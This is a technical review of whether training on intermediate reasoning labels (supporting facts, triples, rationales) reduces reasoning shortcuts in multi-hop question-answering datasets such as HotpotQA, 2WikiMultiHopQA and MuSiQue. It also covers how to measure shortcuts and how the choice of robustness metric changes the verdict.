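# Does supervising intermediate reasoning prevent reasoning shortcuts? Why the answer depends on the dataset, and how to test it fairly

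## Reasoning shortcuts and the supervision of intermediate steps

A reasoning shortcut is a statistical pattern in a dataset that lets a model answer correctly without the reasoning the task's designers intended. Researchers have studied these patterns closely in reading comprehension, where a model must find the answer to a question in a given text. One proposed remedy is to train the model on the steps that lead to an answer as well as on the answer itself. The evidence that this works varies across datasets.

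The problem is easiest to see in multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from two or more passages. *HotpotQA* (2018), by Yang, Qi and colleagues, presents a large collection of them. One asks in which New York city the director of the romantic comedy *Big Stone Gap* is based. One of the paragraphs supplied with the question describes the film and names Adriana Trigiani as its director. Another describes Trigiani, and its first sentence mentions a film director "based in Greenwich Village, New York City". The intended reasoning goes from the film to Trigiani, then from Trigiani to Greenwich Village.

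A model can answer "Greenwich Village" without using the film. The words "based in" and "New York" appear both in the question and right around the answer, so a simple rule like "find the place name that follows 'based in'" is enough. The answer is also in the first sentence of its paragraph, which helps any model that has learned to favour first sentences. Both shortcuts depend on what the other paragraphs contain. If one of them described a second director based in New York, matching words would no longer be enough to identify the answer, and the model would need to know who made the film.

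Existing datasets allow both tricks. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, discuss a HotpotQA question about the honour that footballer Kasper Schmeichel's father received in a 1992 vote by the IFFHS, a football statistics body. A model can find the honour by matching "voted", "IFFHS" and "in 1992", without identifying the father. For the position trick, *Look at the First Sentence* (2020) reports that nearly a third of the training questions in SQuAD, a popular single-passage dataset, have their answer in the first sentence (28,263 of 87,599).

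*A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) defines shortcuts in much the same way as above and adds that a model that relies on them does worse on data from a different distribution or on examples designed to mislead it. A shortcut in this sense is a property of the data, so whether a given model uses it is a separate and harder question.

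Answer-only training, the usual baseline, gives the model the question, the text and the final answer. Greenwich Village counts as correct however the model reached it, so the training signal doesn't favour the two-hop path over matching the words "based in". Intermediate reasoning supervision adds labels for the steps or evidence between question and answer. The hope is that a model which must also identify Trigiani as the director will use that fact when it answers, but it could learn to identify the director and still find the answer by matching words.

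### What the labels look like

"Intermediate supervision" covers several kinds of label, and they ask for quite different things. On the *Big Stone Gap* question they look like this:

| Kind of label | Example |
|---|---|
| Supporting facts | The first sentence of the film paragraph and the first sentence of the Trigiani paragraph |
| Triples (entity-level reasoning) | (Big Stone Gap, is directed by, Adriana Trigiani), followed by (Adriana Trigiani, is from, Greenwich Village, New York City) |
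| Sub-questions | Who directed *Big Stone Gap*? Where in New York is Adriana Trigiani based? |
| Extracted rationale | The phrases "directed by Adriana Trigiani" and "based in Greenwich Village" |
| Free-text rationale | Trigiani made the film and works from Greenwich Village, so that is the answer. |

The supporting facts and triples come from published annotations; the other rows are illustrations. A rationale is a justification for an answer. *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of explanation datasets, distinguishes highlights, which are words, phrases or sentences taken from the input, from free text, which need not reuse the input's words. Supporting facts are highlights made up of whole sentences.

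Labelling whole sentences as supporting facts is imprecise, because a model can mark a sentence as relevant without identifying the one fact that matters. The film sentence, for example, also gives the year, the genre and the producer. Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui (2019) make the general point in *R4C* that finding the right sentences does not fully prove that a system has reasoned. Both supporting facts in this example are also first sentences, so once a model has picked the right two paragraphs, favouring first sentences satisfies the step label as well as the answer label. Supervision of that sort would do little to discourage the shortcut.

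Triples state the link between the two paragraphs, which a marked sentence leaves implicit. Sub-questions do the same as ordinary questions, and they make it easy to detect when a model has skipped a step. In *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) produced sub-questions for 1,000 HotpotQA questions semi-automatically, had people check them, and tested three leading systems of the time on them. Each system got at least one sub-question wrong for between 49.8 and 60.4 per cent of the full questions it had answered correctly. Strict marking explains part of this, since near-miss answers counted as wrong, but the rates stayed high when Tang and colleagues accepted partial matches.

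### How the labels enter training

The simplest method is an added loss. Yang and colleagues attached a small classifier to their question-answering model which estimates, for every sentence, the probability that it is a supporting fact. In general form the model then minimises

L = L_answer + λ · L_steps,

where L_answer penalises wrong answers, L_steps penalises wrong step labels, and λ sets how much the steps count. Setting λ to zero gives answer-only training. The two tasks share the lower layers of the network, so learning one can change the representations available to the other. But the part that produces the answer still has access to the full text, and the formula contains no term that penalises a right answer reached by the wrong route.

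A select-then-predict pipeline is stricter. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which one component produces a mask z, a string of zeros and ones over the sentences or words of the input x, and a second component predicts the answer from the selected text alone. Where human rationales exist, an extra loss pushes z towards the human selection. Because the pipeline can also learn what to select from answers alone, testing the supervision requires comparing the same pipeline with and without the human labels. Comparing a pipeline with an ordinary model tests the architecture instead. The mask doesn't rule out shortcuts either, since a predictor given only the sentence about Trigiani could still answer Greenwich Village.

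Language models allow a third method, in which the model learns to write out its steps as text before answering. The answer need not follow from those steps. *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) checks the rationales that Qwen3-8B, a language model, wrote for 1,319 mathematics problems. It found that 33 of the 1,201 correct rationales came with a wrong answer, and 8 of the 118 incorrect ones came with a right answer.

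Finally, a trainer can reward the steps through process supervision, which gives feedback on each step of a language model's written reasoning. Outcome supervision scores only the final answer.

### Three datasets and a score

Yang and colleagues built HotpotQA from the hyperlinks in the first paragraphs of English Wikipedia articles. When one of these links led to an article on a hand-curated list, they showed crowd workers the opening paragraphs of both articles. The workers wrote a question that needed both paragraphs and marked the sentences that supported the answer. These are called bridge questions because they reach the answer through an intermediate entity. For comparison questions, which compare a property of two entities, the workers saw paragraphs about two entities from one of 42 lists of similar things. The dataset has 112,779 questions and is still used to test language models,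 for instance in *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026).

In the setting that matters most here, each question comes with its two source paragraphs and eight distractors, which were found by searching for text similar to the question. The workers had not seen the distractors when they wrote the questions. Jiang and Bansal attribute the word-matching shortcut to the fact that nobody had checked whether the distractors would actually distract. They found the shortcut in 26 of the 50 bridge questions they sampled. Yang and colleagues had estimated that only about 6 per cent of a sample of 100 questions could be answered from a single paragraph. The figures are compatible because the samples and criteria differ. Justifying the answer to the *Big Stone Gap* question requires two paragraphs, though one may be enough to guess it.

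R4C, short for "Right for the Right Reasons RC" (reading comprehension), adds triples to a small part of HotpotQA. Inoue and colleagues tested 256 crowd workers and kept 45. For each question, three workers read the supporting articles, chose an answer and then wrote their reasoning as short statements with a subject, a relation and an object. The dataset has 4,588 questions with three sets of triples each. Other workers judged whether the triples alone were enough to answer the question. The majority said yes for 95.2 per cent of the sets, and Inoue and colleagues removed questions that failed this check from the final evaluation portion. Workers chose their own wording, so Trigiani "is from" Greenwich Village in the triple but is "based in" it in the article. A model trained on such labels has to learn many phrasings of one relation from only a few thousand examples.

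By contrast, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used a program to generate the 192,606 questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA, as described in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*. The program drew on Wikipedia summaries and on Wikidata, a database that stores facts as triples. It filled hand-written templates with entities that shared a relation or formed a chain. Some chains used one of 28 logical rules. For example, if a's father is b and b's father is c, then c is a's grandfather, and the question can ask for the grandfather directly. For bridge questions, the program also checked that the first paragraph mentioned the intermediate entity and did not contain the answer. About half the questions involve a comparison, and one type of these requires finding two intermediate entities, such as the directors of two films, before comparing them.

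Every question in 2WikiMultiHopQA has supporting facts and triples. The triples come from the database, so their relations have a fixed vocabulary. The supporting facts are less reliable because the program that selected them took the first sentence that mentioned the relevant entity and assumed that it stated the relation. In one case it paired "spouse" with a sentence that only describes Rakel Dink as the head of the Hrant Dink Foundation. Ho and colleagues added filters for such mismatches but still found 8 in a sample of 100 training questions.

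The usual metric is exact match (EM), the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer. "Greenwich Village" would earn no credit if the reference were "Greenwich Village, New York City". EM doesn't measure how the model reached its answer, so a model that matched "based in" gets the same credit for a correct answer as one that identified the director.

### Early results and the survey's judgement

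When Yang and colleagues added the supporting-fact loss to their model, its exact match (EM) score on HotpotQA rose from 42.79 to 44.44. These first results don't show whether the extra labels improved the model's reasoning, because better use of the same shortcuts could also have raised the score.

Jiang and Bansal found that supporting-fact labels made one model more robust to shortcuts on HotpotQA but did not help another. They added decoy documents that could mislead a model relying on word matching but left the correct answer valid. With answer-only training, the decoys reduced the score of their baseline, which had no mechanism for taking the question in stages, from 42.32 to 26.67 EM, a drop of 15.65 points. With supporting-fact labels, it fell from 43.12 to 34.00, a drop of 9.12 points. The second model was built to attend to different parts of the question at each hop, and its drop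 grew slightly with the labels, from 12.97 points to 14.11. Jiang and Bansal suggest that, without the extra task, this model could fit itself more closely to answer prediction. They had also already trained it to find the intermediate entity, which is another form of step supervision, so the supporting-fact labels may have added little.

In 2022 the survey by Ho and colleagues still listed training on intermediate tasks as a direction for future work. They wanted to see whether a controlled model that handled every step would still take shortcuts. Their 2023 revision described the results so far as "quite sensitive to the datasets" and found no comprehensive analysis of the question. They based this judgement on two studies. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), which shares three authors with the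 four-author survey, tested one training method on two multi-hop datasets. Chen and colleagues tested rationale models on tasks such as fact checking and reading comprehension. The survey did not count Jiang and Bansal's comparison here because it treats their work under adversarial data. Both studies used BERT-type models, which classify a text or pick an answer out of it, and the survey left large language models to future work.

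## Stating the claim so that a test could refute it

The argument for intermediate supervision starts from the fact that many different solutions can produce the same right answers. In a simple example from *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), a model sees two images of handwritten digits, and the only label is their sum, 10. Nine pairs fit this label, from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1, and the label doesn't show which pair is in the images. One labelled image of each digit shows the model what that digit looks like, which leaves only the right pair.

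Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, count how many wrong solutions step labels remove. They study neuro-symbolic models, in which a neural network turns the input into symbols and fixed logical rules compute the answer from those symbols. In their test task the symbols are three bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones is odd or even. Four of the eight possible combinations are odd and four are even. A network that misreads one odd combination as another still answers correctly, so there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 ways of reading the bits that get every answer right. Only one of them reads the bits correctly. (Research on these models calls each of the others a reasoning shortcut, so in that field the term refers to a solution and not to a pattern in the data.)

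Labelling the bits of one combination divides the number of solutions by four under their formula. Labelling four of the eight combinations still leaves 256 solutions, and all eight must be labelled to leave only one. The digit example needs fewer labels because its method matches each digit separately against a labelled image, while this count doesn't restrict the network that way. So step labels can rule out wrong solutions, but a few labels may not rule out enough of them.

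### Two experiments that support the claim

*Benefits of Intermediate Annotations in Reading Comprehension* (Dua, Singh and Gardner, 2020) makes the same argument about text. It uses DROP, a dataset whose questions require counting and arithmetic over a passage. One question asks how many touchdown passes the American football player Jay Cutler threw in the second half of a game. The answer is 3, and a model is meant to find the passes and count them. But it could also copy the 3 from the passage's mention of a 3-yard pass, or get it by adding or subtracting other numbers.

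Dua and colleagues paid crowd workers to highlight the essential parts of the passage for 8,500 questions from DROP and 2,000 from Quoref, a dataset that tests whether a model can work out which person or thing a phrase refers to. They then trained existing models to predict the highlights as well as the answer, using an added loss.

To test the effect on shortcuts, Dua and colleagues drew small training samples that kept a known bias from each dataset, and test sets that balanced it out. In DROP, the answers 1, 2 and 3 make up 18 per cent of the training data, so a model can gain by favouring them. In Quoref, about 65 per cent of the answers are names that appear in the first sentence. The researchers then spent a little more on each training set, either on new questions or on highlights for existing ones. For DROP the extra sum was $250, which at their prices bought about 625 questions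 or 2,500 highlights.

| Added to the biased training set | DROP: F1 | DROP: confusion loss | Quoref: F1 | Quoref: confusion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.6 | 101.5 | 61.8 | 103.0 |
| More questions | 25.5 | 107.5 | 62.7 | 109.0 |
| Highlights at the same cost | 28.1 | 94.5 | 64.3 | 97.0 |

F1 gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer. Confusion loss rises when a model's errors are concentrated on a few answers, so lower is better. The highlights improved both measures on both datasets, while more questions from the same biased source worsened confusion loss.

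Matching the cost makes this a stronger comparison than one in which the supervised model gets more data, but the higher F1 could still have another explanation. Highlights also improved the models on ordinary test data, by 4 to 5 points when the budget was small, and some of that improvement would carry over to a balanced test set even if the models relied on the bias as much as before. The pattern of errors is better evidence that they relied on it less. On DROP, the false positive rate fell from 47.7 to 39.6 per cent for the three most common answers and rose from 30.4 to 36.3 per cent for the other seven. A model that had only become more accurate overall should not make more false guesses of the rarer answers.

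Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training*, train a model to be less confident when the evidence is incomplete. In their example, the question is which country became independent when World War II ended, and the passage says only that Korea became independent in 1945. The passage doesn't say when the war ended, but a model may still answer "Korea" because the question asks for a country.

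Their method needs no human step labels. For HotpotQA questions, they build passages that contain the answer sentence but lack some of the supporting evidence. To find the full evidence, they measure how a trained model's confidence in the right answer changes as they add or remove each sentence. They label up to five sentences with the largest effect as evidence. On the training set, these labels included 87 per cent of the sentences that people had marked, but people had not marked 39 per cent of the selected sentences. They then train one part of the network to answer from the incomplete passages so that it learns the shortcuts. They penalise the main answer predictor for resembling that part on those passages, and also train it on the full evidence so that it stays confident when the evidence is complete.

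Lee and colleagues tested the result on a challenge set. From the 7,405 questions in HotpotQA's development set, they removed every question that a baseline model reading one paragraph at a time could answer even partly, which left 1,653. Given pairs of paragraphs, the baseline scored 30.07 F1 on these questions and their model scored 41.69. The comparison favours their model, because they kept only questions the baseline had failed and trained the baseline only on single paragraphs.

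Removing the evidence labels from the paper's own model gives a fairer comparison. With the labels, the full version of the model scored 70.21 F1 on the original set and 44.57 on the challenge set. Without them, it scored 66.42 and 40.75. The labels therefore added 3.79 points on the original set and 3.82 on the challenge set. If they worked mainly by blocking shortcuts, the gain should be larger on the challenge set. The incomplete passages, which target shortcuts most directly, added almost nothing on the challenge set by themselves. A model trained with them but without the full-evidence examples scored 40.78 there.

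Another of their results is more favourable. When the model received only single paragraphs, which rarely hold all the evidence for a HotpotQA question, it scored 32.61 F1, against 68.65 for the baseline. The baseline's training exaggerates this gap too, but a model that needs the full evidence should score low on this test.

### Predicting the steps without using them

Lee and colleagues' penalty acts on the answer predictor itself, unlike the more common added loss. With the added loss, a model can mark the right supporting facts for the *Big Stone Gap* question and still find its answer by matching "based in". Raising λ, the weight on the steps, doesn't prevent this, because it only increases the penalty for wrong step labels.

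The argument from ambiguity assumes that the model derives its answer from the steps. Step labels rule out wrong steps, but they rule out wrong routes to the answer only if that assumption holds. It holds for the models that Marconato and colleagues study, because fixed rules compute the answer from the symbols. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) contrasts these with models trained on a "semantic loss", where a network predicts both the symbols and the answer, and an extra term penalises it when the two are logically inconsistent. At test time the network predicts the answer directly, so the answer is not guaranteed to agree with the symbols on new data. The added loss in question answering constrains the answer even less, because it has no consistency term.

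Probability theory shows the same freedom. The probability of an answer a and an explanation e, given an input x, factors in two ways:

p(a, e | x) = p(e | x) · p(a | x, e) = p(a | x) · p(e | x, a).

According to *Are Training Resources Insufficient?* (2021), a model can explain before it predicts (the first form) or predict before it explains (the second). The two forms are mathematically equivalent, but a model using the second has already produced its answer when it produces the explanation. The baseline in *QED* (2020), which introduces a dataset of explanations for question answering, uses the second form. Its two parts share representations of the text, but nothing else links the answer to the explanation.

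Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, also trained models to give the answer before the rationale, because earlier work had found that this order improved task performance. Training with rationales could make the models more robust when data was scarce, but tended to make them less robust when data was plentiful. Putting the rationale first doesn't guarantee that the model will use it either, since p(a | x, e) still includes the whole input x, and the model can answer from x alone.

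A defender of the added loss can reply that shared layers make the step information easy to use, so training will tend to find solutions that use it. This may well be true, but it is a hypothesis about which of several equally good solutions training tends to reach, and only experiments can test it.

### Four meanings of "prevents"

Testing whether step labels prevent a particular shortcut usually requires a debiased set, which is a test set altered so that the shortcut no longer works but the correct answers stay the same. Even then, the claim that step labels prevent the shortcut can mean several things, and a result that refutes one of them may not refute the others.

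| What the claim could mean | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The score falls less when the shortcut stops working | A drop as large as under answer-only training, or larger |
| The score is higher once the shortcut has stopped working | A score on the debiased set no higher than under answer-only training |
| The model answers changed questions correctly | No gain on questions such as "Who directed *Big Stone Gap*?" |
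| The answer depends on the steps | The same answer after someone edits the steps so that they imply a different one |

Some researchers define spurious success only by how far accuracy drops when a problem is rewritten. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) starts with problems that a language model always solves and measures its accuracy on several kinds of rewrite, such as new names, added distractions or typing errors. It labels the model's success on a problem "robust" if accuracy never falls by more than 0.10, and "spurious" if some kind of rewrite lowers it by at least 0.25. Yet one kind of rewrite changes the question by adding a premise that contradicts the rest of the problem, so the correct response becomes that no solution exists. A model could handle every new name and typing error, miss the contradiction, and get the same "spurious" label as a model that fails when the names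 change.

A higher score on the debiased set is probably what most users want, but it is weaker evidence of what caused the improvement. The model may have become better at reading in general, or it may have found another shortcut that the alteration left in place. Changed questions are harder to answer by a memorised association, because the same text now calls for a different answer. Failing them doesn't prove that a model took a shortcut, though, since the new form of question may be unfamiliar. The two tests can also give different results. Ho and colleagues found in 2023 that step labels reduced the drop in score on debiased versions of 2WikiMultiHopQA but did not help with changed questions.

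Testing whether a model's answer depends on its steps requires changing the steps. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) did this in *Breaking the Chain* with 12 language models on four tasks in which the steps fully determine the answer. In one task, the model fills in a marking scheme and adds up the marks. After a model had written its steps and answer, they edited the steps and asked for the answer again. On a fact-checking task, the models' original answers agreed with their own steps in about 72 per cent of cases on average, but the answers agreed with the steps both before and after the edit in only about 49 per cent. The gap was widest when Qwen3-235B, the largest model, predicted the output of short programs, where the corresponding figures were 74 and 16 per cent. Much of the problem disappeared when an external tool computed the answer from the steps.

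The models wrote these steps because a prompt asked for them, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of training on step labels. It does show that agreement between steps and answers is poor evidence that the answers depend on the steps. But a model that ignores an edited step has not necessarily taken a shortcut. Somov and colleagues suggest that a model that is good at code can work out the output directly from the program, which the edit left unchanged. Dependence on the steps doesn't rule out shortcuts either. A model might choose its supporting facts because they are first sentences, and then answer entirely from them.

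### How far the claim reaches

The claim's scope matters as much as its meaning. The narrowest version covers a single dataset, such as the claim that step labels reduce position bias on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and new training runs on that dataset can refute it.

A broader claim covers all datasets with a stated property, such as having more than half of the answers in the first sentence. A dataset with this property and no supervision effect would count against the claim. This test works only if researchers name the property in advance and measure it separately from the drop. If the claim covers only datasets where "the shortcut is strong enough", and the only sign of a strong shortcut is that supervision helped, no result can refute it.

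The broadest claim is about datasets in general. If it means every dataset, one clear exception refutes it. If it means datasets on average, a test needs a reasonable sample of datasets and a rule for combining the results.

The experiment by Lee and colleagues covers only HotpotQA. The one by Dua and colleagues is consistent with a claim about datasets with heavily skewed answers, but it covers only two datasets. Papers often claim more than this sort of evidence supports. For example, the abstract of Ho and colleagues' 2023 paper describes step labels as "helpful in preventing reasoning shortcuts in the multihop QA task", but its results section describes their effect on one of the paper's two datasets as inconsistent.

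### How the measure can decide the verdict

Let S_orig be a model's score on the original test set and S_deb its score on the debiased set. Then:

absolute drop = S_orig − S_deb (in points)

relative drop = 100 × (S_orig − S_deb) / S_orig (in per cent)

supervision effect = drop under answer-only training − drop under intermediate supervision

A positive supervision effect means that the step labels reduced the drop. With absolute drops, the same quantity can be written another way:

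supervision effect = gain from step labels on the debiased set − gain from step labels on the original set.

So step labels can raise the score on the debiased set and still have a negative supervision effect, if they raise the score on the original set by more.

The choice between absolute and relative drops matters when the two models start from different scores. *Too Big to Fool* (2024) argues for the relative measure with an example of two models that each lose 5 points, one falling from 80 to 75 and the other from 60 to 55. Their relative drops are 6.25 and 8.33 per cent, because the weaker model lost a larger share of its starting score. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* the choice makes no difference, because every problem starts from an accuracy of 1.

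The results from Lee and colleagues show how far the measures can diverge. Treating their challenge set as if it were a debiased set, the absolute supervision effect is 3.82 − 3.79 = 0.03 points, or practically nothing. The relative drop, however, goes from 38.6 per cent without the labels to 36.5 per cent with them, an effect of 2.1 percentage points. (The challenge set is a selection of harder questions, not an altered version of the same ones, so this only illustrates the arithmetic.)

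Relative drops also have problems, especially when researchers compute one for each question and then average the results. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as a drop of 87.5 per cent, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 counts as a drop of minus 700 per cent. A few such rises can dominate the average. If the original score is zero and the new one isn't, the relative drop is undefined. Computing one drop from the scores on the whole test set mostly avoids both problems.

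Neither kind of drop shows which model ends up with the better score. HotpotQA-small, the part of HotpotQA for which R4C supplies triples, provides a real case. Ho and colleagues trained the same model on it with and without step labels, then added one unrelated sentence to each paragraph to disturb position bias. They report relative drops, from which the other figures follow:

| Training | Original EM | Relative drop | EM on the debiased set | Absolute drop |
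|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 52.89 | 3.01% | 51.3 | 1.6 points |
| Answers, supporting facts and triples | 54.74 | 5.05% | 52.0 | 2.8 points |

The supervision effect is negative on both measures, about −2.0 percentage points for relative drops and −1.2 points for absolute drops. If "prevents" means a smaller drop, the step labels made matters worse. But the model with step labels scores about 0.7 points higher on the debiased set, so someone who looks only at final scores would conclude that the labels helped.

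Both differences are small. The 0.7 points amount to about six of the 917 test questions. Ho and colleagues generated the debiased set five times, choosing the added sentences at random. The supervised model had the larger drop in all five versions and the higher final score in four.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) discusses the same conflict using two hypothetical models, one whose score falls from 0.80 to 0.75 on the altered data and one whose score falls from 0.90 to 0.76. It proposes that a useful method should raise the score on the altered data, and by more than its gain on the original data would predict. On HotpotQA-small, the step labels narrowly meet the first condition. They would fail the second if gains on the original set normally carried over in full, because the expected gain on the debiased set would then be 1.85 points.

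## Measuring which shortcuts a dataset offers

Without step labels, the model in the HotpotQA-small experiment lost only about 1.6 points on the debiased set. If step labels had removed this drop completely, the supervision effect would have been about 1.6 points. The small drop could mean that the model made little use of the shortcut, or that the shortcut worked on too few questions to matter. Measuring the shortcuts before training helps distinguish these explanations and shows which debiased sets are worth building.

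Researchers have four ways to measure which shortcuts a dataset offers. They can withhold information that a question should require, add text that misleads models that rely on a shortcut, count the questions that show a known pattern, or build a dataset in which they control how common the shortcut is.

### Withholding information

If a model answers well without information that the questions should require, the dataset must contain a shortcut. The simplest test is to give the model the question without the passage. The survey by Ho and colleagues reports that on one task from bAbI, a collection of artificial reasoning exercises, a model that saw only the question scored 91 per cent, while the best model that also saw the passage scored 93.

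Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tried this on WikiHop, a multi-hop dataset that supplies a list of candidate answers. A model that saw only the question and the candidates answered 59.7 per cent of questions correctly, while three published systems that read the passages scored between 56.0 and 64.8 per cent. If a question asks for someone's employer and only one candidate is an organisation, for example, a model can choose that candidate without reading the passages.

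The answer format alone can create a shortcut. HotpotQA normally has no candidate answers, but when Chen and Durrett gave each question nine wrong options, chosen at random from the entities in its paragraphs, the same method scored 68.0 per cent. Two models that read the paragraphs scored only slightly higher, at 68.8 and 70.0 per cent.

To measure shortcuts in the usual form of HotpotQA, a test should let a model read every paragraph but prevent it from combining them. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, trained a BERT model that reads each of the ten paragraphs separately and keeps the answer from the most promising one. It scored 67.08 F1, compared with 69.76 for the best system they listed. In one example, the question is about the former name of the animal whose habitat a certain nature reserve protects. Only one of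 the ten paragraphs describes an animal, the bonobo, so a model can find "pygmy chimpanzee" there without reading about the reserve.

People can do this too. On 200 bridge questions, graduate students scored 87.37 F1 with all ten paragraphs, and a different group scored 82.06 without one of the two source paragraphs. Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand to find out why one paragraph was so often enough:

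| Finding | Share of bridge questions |
|---|---|
| The question needs both paragraphs | 27% |
| One paragraph is enough because the distractors are weak | 35% |
| One paragraph is enough because the question gives more clues than necessary | 26% |
| The question never involved two steps | 8% |
| The reference answer is wrong or ambiguous | 4% |

Better distractors could fix only the 35 per cent. Comparison questions are less affected, and the single-paragraph model scored close to chance on most of them.

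A single-paragraph model shows whether a dataset allows a shortcut, but a model that can combine paragraphs may not use it. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) presents a test that works on any model. It measures disconnected reasoning, which the paper defines as reaching an answer without using one supporting fact to select or interpret another.

For the *Big Stone Gap* question, the test removes the paragraph about the film and records the model's answer and confidence. It then restores that paragraph, removes the one about Trigiani and runs the model again. If the more confident of the two answers is "Greenwich Village", the model could have answered without connecting the paragraphs, because it never saw both at once. When a question has more than two supporting facts, the test is repeated for every way of dividing them into two groups,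 and the question counts as answerable without connecting all the facts if any division produces the correct answer.

Trivedi and colleagues applied this to XLNet, a 2019 language model that scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA. Disconnected reasoning could account for all but 17.5 of those points. It left about the same number of points unexplained for a much simpler and older model, so most of XLNet's improvement over that model came from better disconnected reasoning.

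Training XLNet on the versions with missing paragraphs measures the dataset instead of the model. XLNet still scored 59.8 F1 on answers, 91.2 F1 on identifying supporting paragraphs, and 75.7 F1 on identifying supporting sentences. This is a problem for step supervision, because a model can learn to predict most supporting facts without learning how they connect.

The test has two weaknesses. A model might use both paragraphs when it has them and fall back on word matching only when one is missing. The test also penalises background knowledge. A model that already knows who directed *Big Stone Gap* can make the right connection without the film paragraph, and the test counts this as disconnected reasoning.

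### How HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue compare

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) presents a dataset of about 25,000 questions on which disconnected reasoning should not improve a model's accuracy. If a model performs each step correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it completes all k steps with probability pᵏ. If it can answer the last step correctly on its own with probability r, skipping the earlier steps improves its accuracy whenever r is greater than pᵏ. With p = 0.9 and four steps, pᵏ is about 0.66, so a model that can guess the last step correctly 70 per cent of the time does better by skipping the rest.

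To keep r low, Trivedi and colleagues built their questions from single-step ones and filtered the combinations. For example, "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" combines "Who was the first President of Namibia?" with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" The filter hides "Sam Nujoma" in the second question and discards the pair if a trained model can still answer. It also checks whether the model can answer without the passage.

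A single-hop model scored about 30 F1 points lower on MuSiQue than on earlier datasets, and MuSiQue's disconnected-reasoning score was well below those of HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. In 2020, Ho and colleagues found that a single-hop BERT model scored 8.7 F1 points lower on 2WikiMultiHopQA than on HotpotQA. These lower scores could mean that a dataset offers fewer shortcuts, but they could also mean that it is harder in general. Ho and colleagues' multi-hop baseline also answered questions less well on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and the gap between people and models is three times as large on MuSiQue as on the older datasets.

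Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, reduce this problem by looking only at questions that a model answers correctly with the full text. They delete the evidence for one step at a time and measure how often the model then fails. As a control, they delete the same amount of unrelated text. The figures below are averages for three recent language models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max:

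| Dataset | Deletions of evidence that blocked a correct answer | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, unrelated text deleted | Accuracy, evidence for one step deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6% | 81.2% | 81.5% | 69.7% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0% | 88.6% | 89.1% | 74.5% |
| MuSiQue | 27.4% | 87.4% | 87.3% | 65.4% |

MuSiQue is again the hardest dataset to answer by other means, but the models still recovered from nearly three-quarters of the deletions on it. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA had nearly the same results as each other.

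These figures reflect more than dataset shortcuts. All three datasets draw on Wikipedia, and a language model may remember the deleted fact or may have learned a direct association between the first entity and the final answer, which lets it skip the intermediate one. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, describes research on models that answer without writing out their steps. Their performance fell by nearly a factor of three when the researchers removed such direct associations. These associations come from the model's earlier training, so checking the benchmark's text won't find them.

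Tao and colleagues therefore rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions with fictional names, so that models couldn't answer from memory. They also added false trails that lead to other answers. In one example, the right museum displays a manuscript by Evan Hale's son, while another museum displays one by his nephew. The share of deletions that blocked a correct answer rose from 27.4 to 94.4 per cent, and the models still answered between 68.5 and 83.5 per cent of the questions correctly with the full text. About two-thirds of their wrong answers were ones that the planned false trails led to, which suggests that the trails misled the models and that garbled text was not the main difficulty. The overall rise doesn't show how much the new names and the false trails each contributed.

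*Omanic* (2026) instead provides 967 expert-reviewed, four-step questions with a reference answer for each step. These answers help locate the step where a model fails, but they don't show that its final answer depends on the steps.

### Adding decoys

Withholding evidence can reveal that a shortcut exists without identifying it, whereas decoys target a particular shortcut. Jiang and Bansal made decoys by altering a copy of the paragraph that contains the answer. For example, one HotpotQA question asks which city is home to the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier once worked. The company is Tata Consultancy Services, and the answer is Mumbai. Their program first replaced "Mumbai" with "Delhi" in the copy. This alone would have contradicted the right answer, so the program also replaced the company's name with the title of a random article. The decoy therefore describes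 an Indian IT company called "Valencia Street Circuit Limited" with headquarters in Delhi. A model that searches for "headquartered" now finds two cities, but only Mumbai fits the question.

The decoys replaced existing distractors, so the number of paragraphs stayed the same. When the baseline model answered correctly on the original text but failed with decoys, its new answer overlapped a decoy in 96.3 per cent of cases. This is good evidence that the decoys worked as intended and that the model wasn't just confused by the changed text.

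Jiang and Bansal also added examples with decoys to the training data, which changed the effect of the supporting-fact labels. The table gives the drops in EM points when decoys appear in the test set:

| Model | Training data | Drop without supporting-fact labels | Drop with them | Supervision effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Original | 15.65 | 9.12 | 6.53 |
| Baseline | Decoys added | 3.90 | 0.47 | 3.43 |
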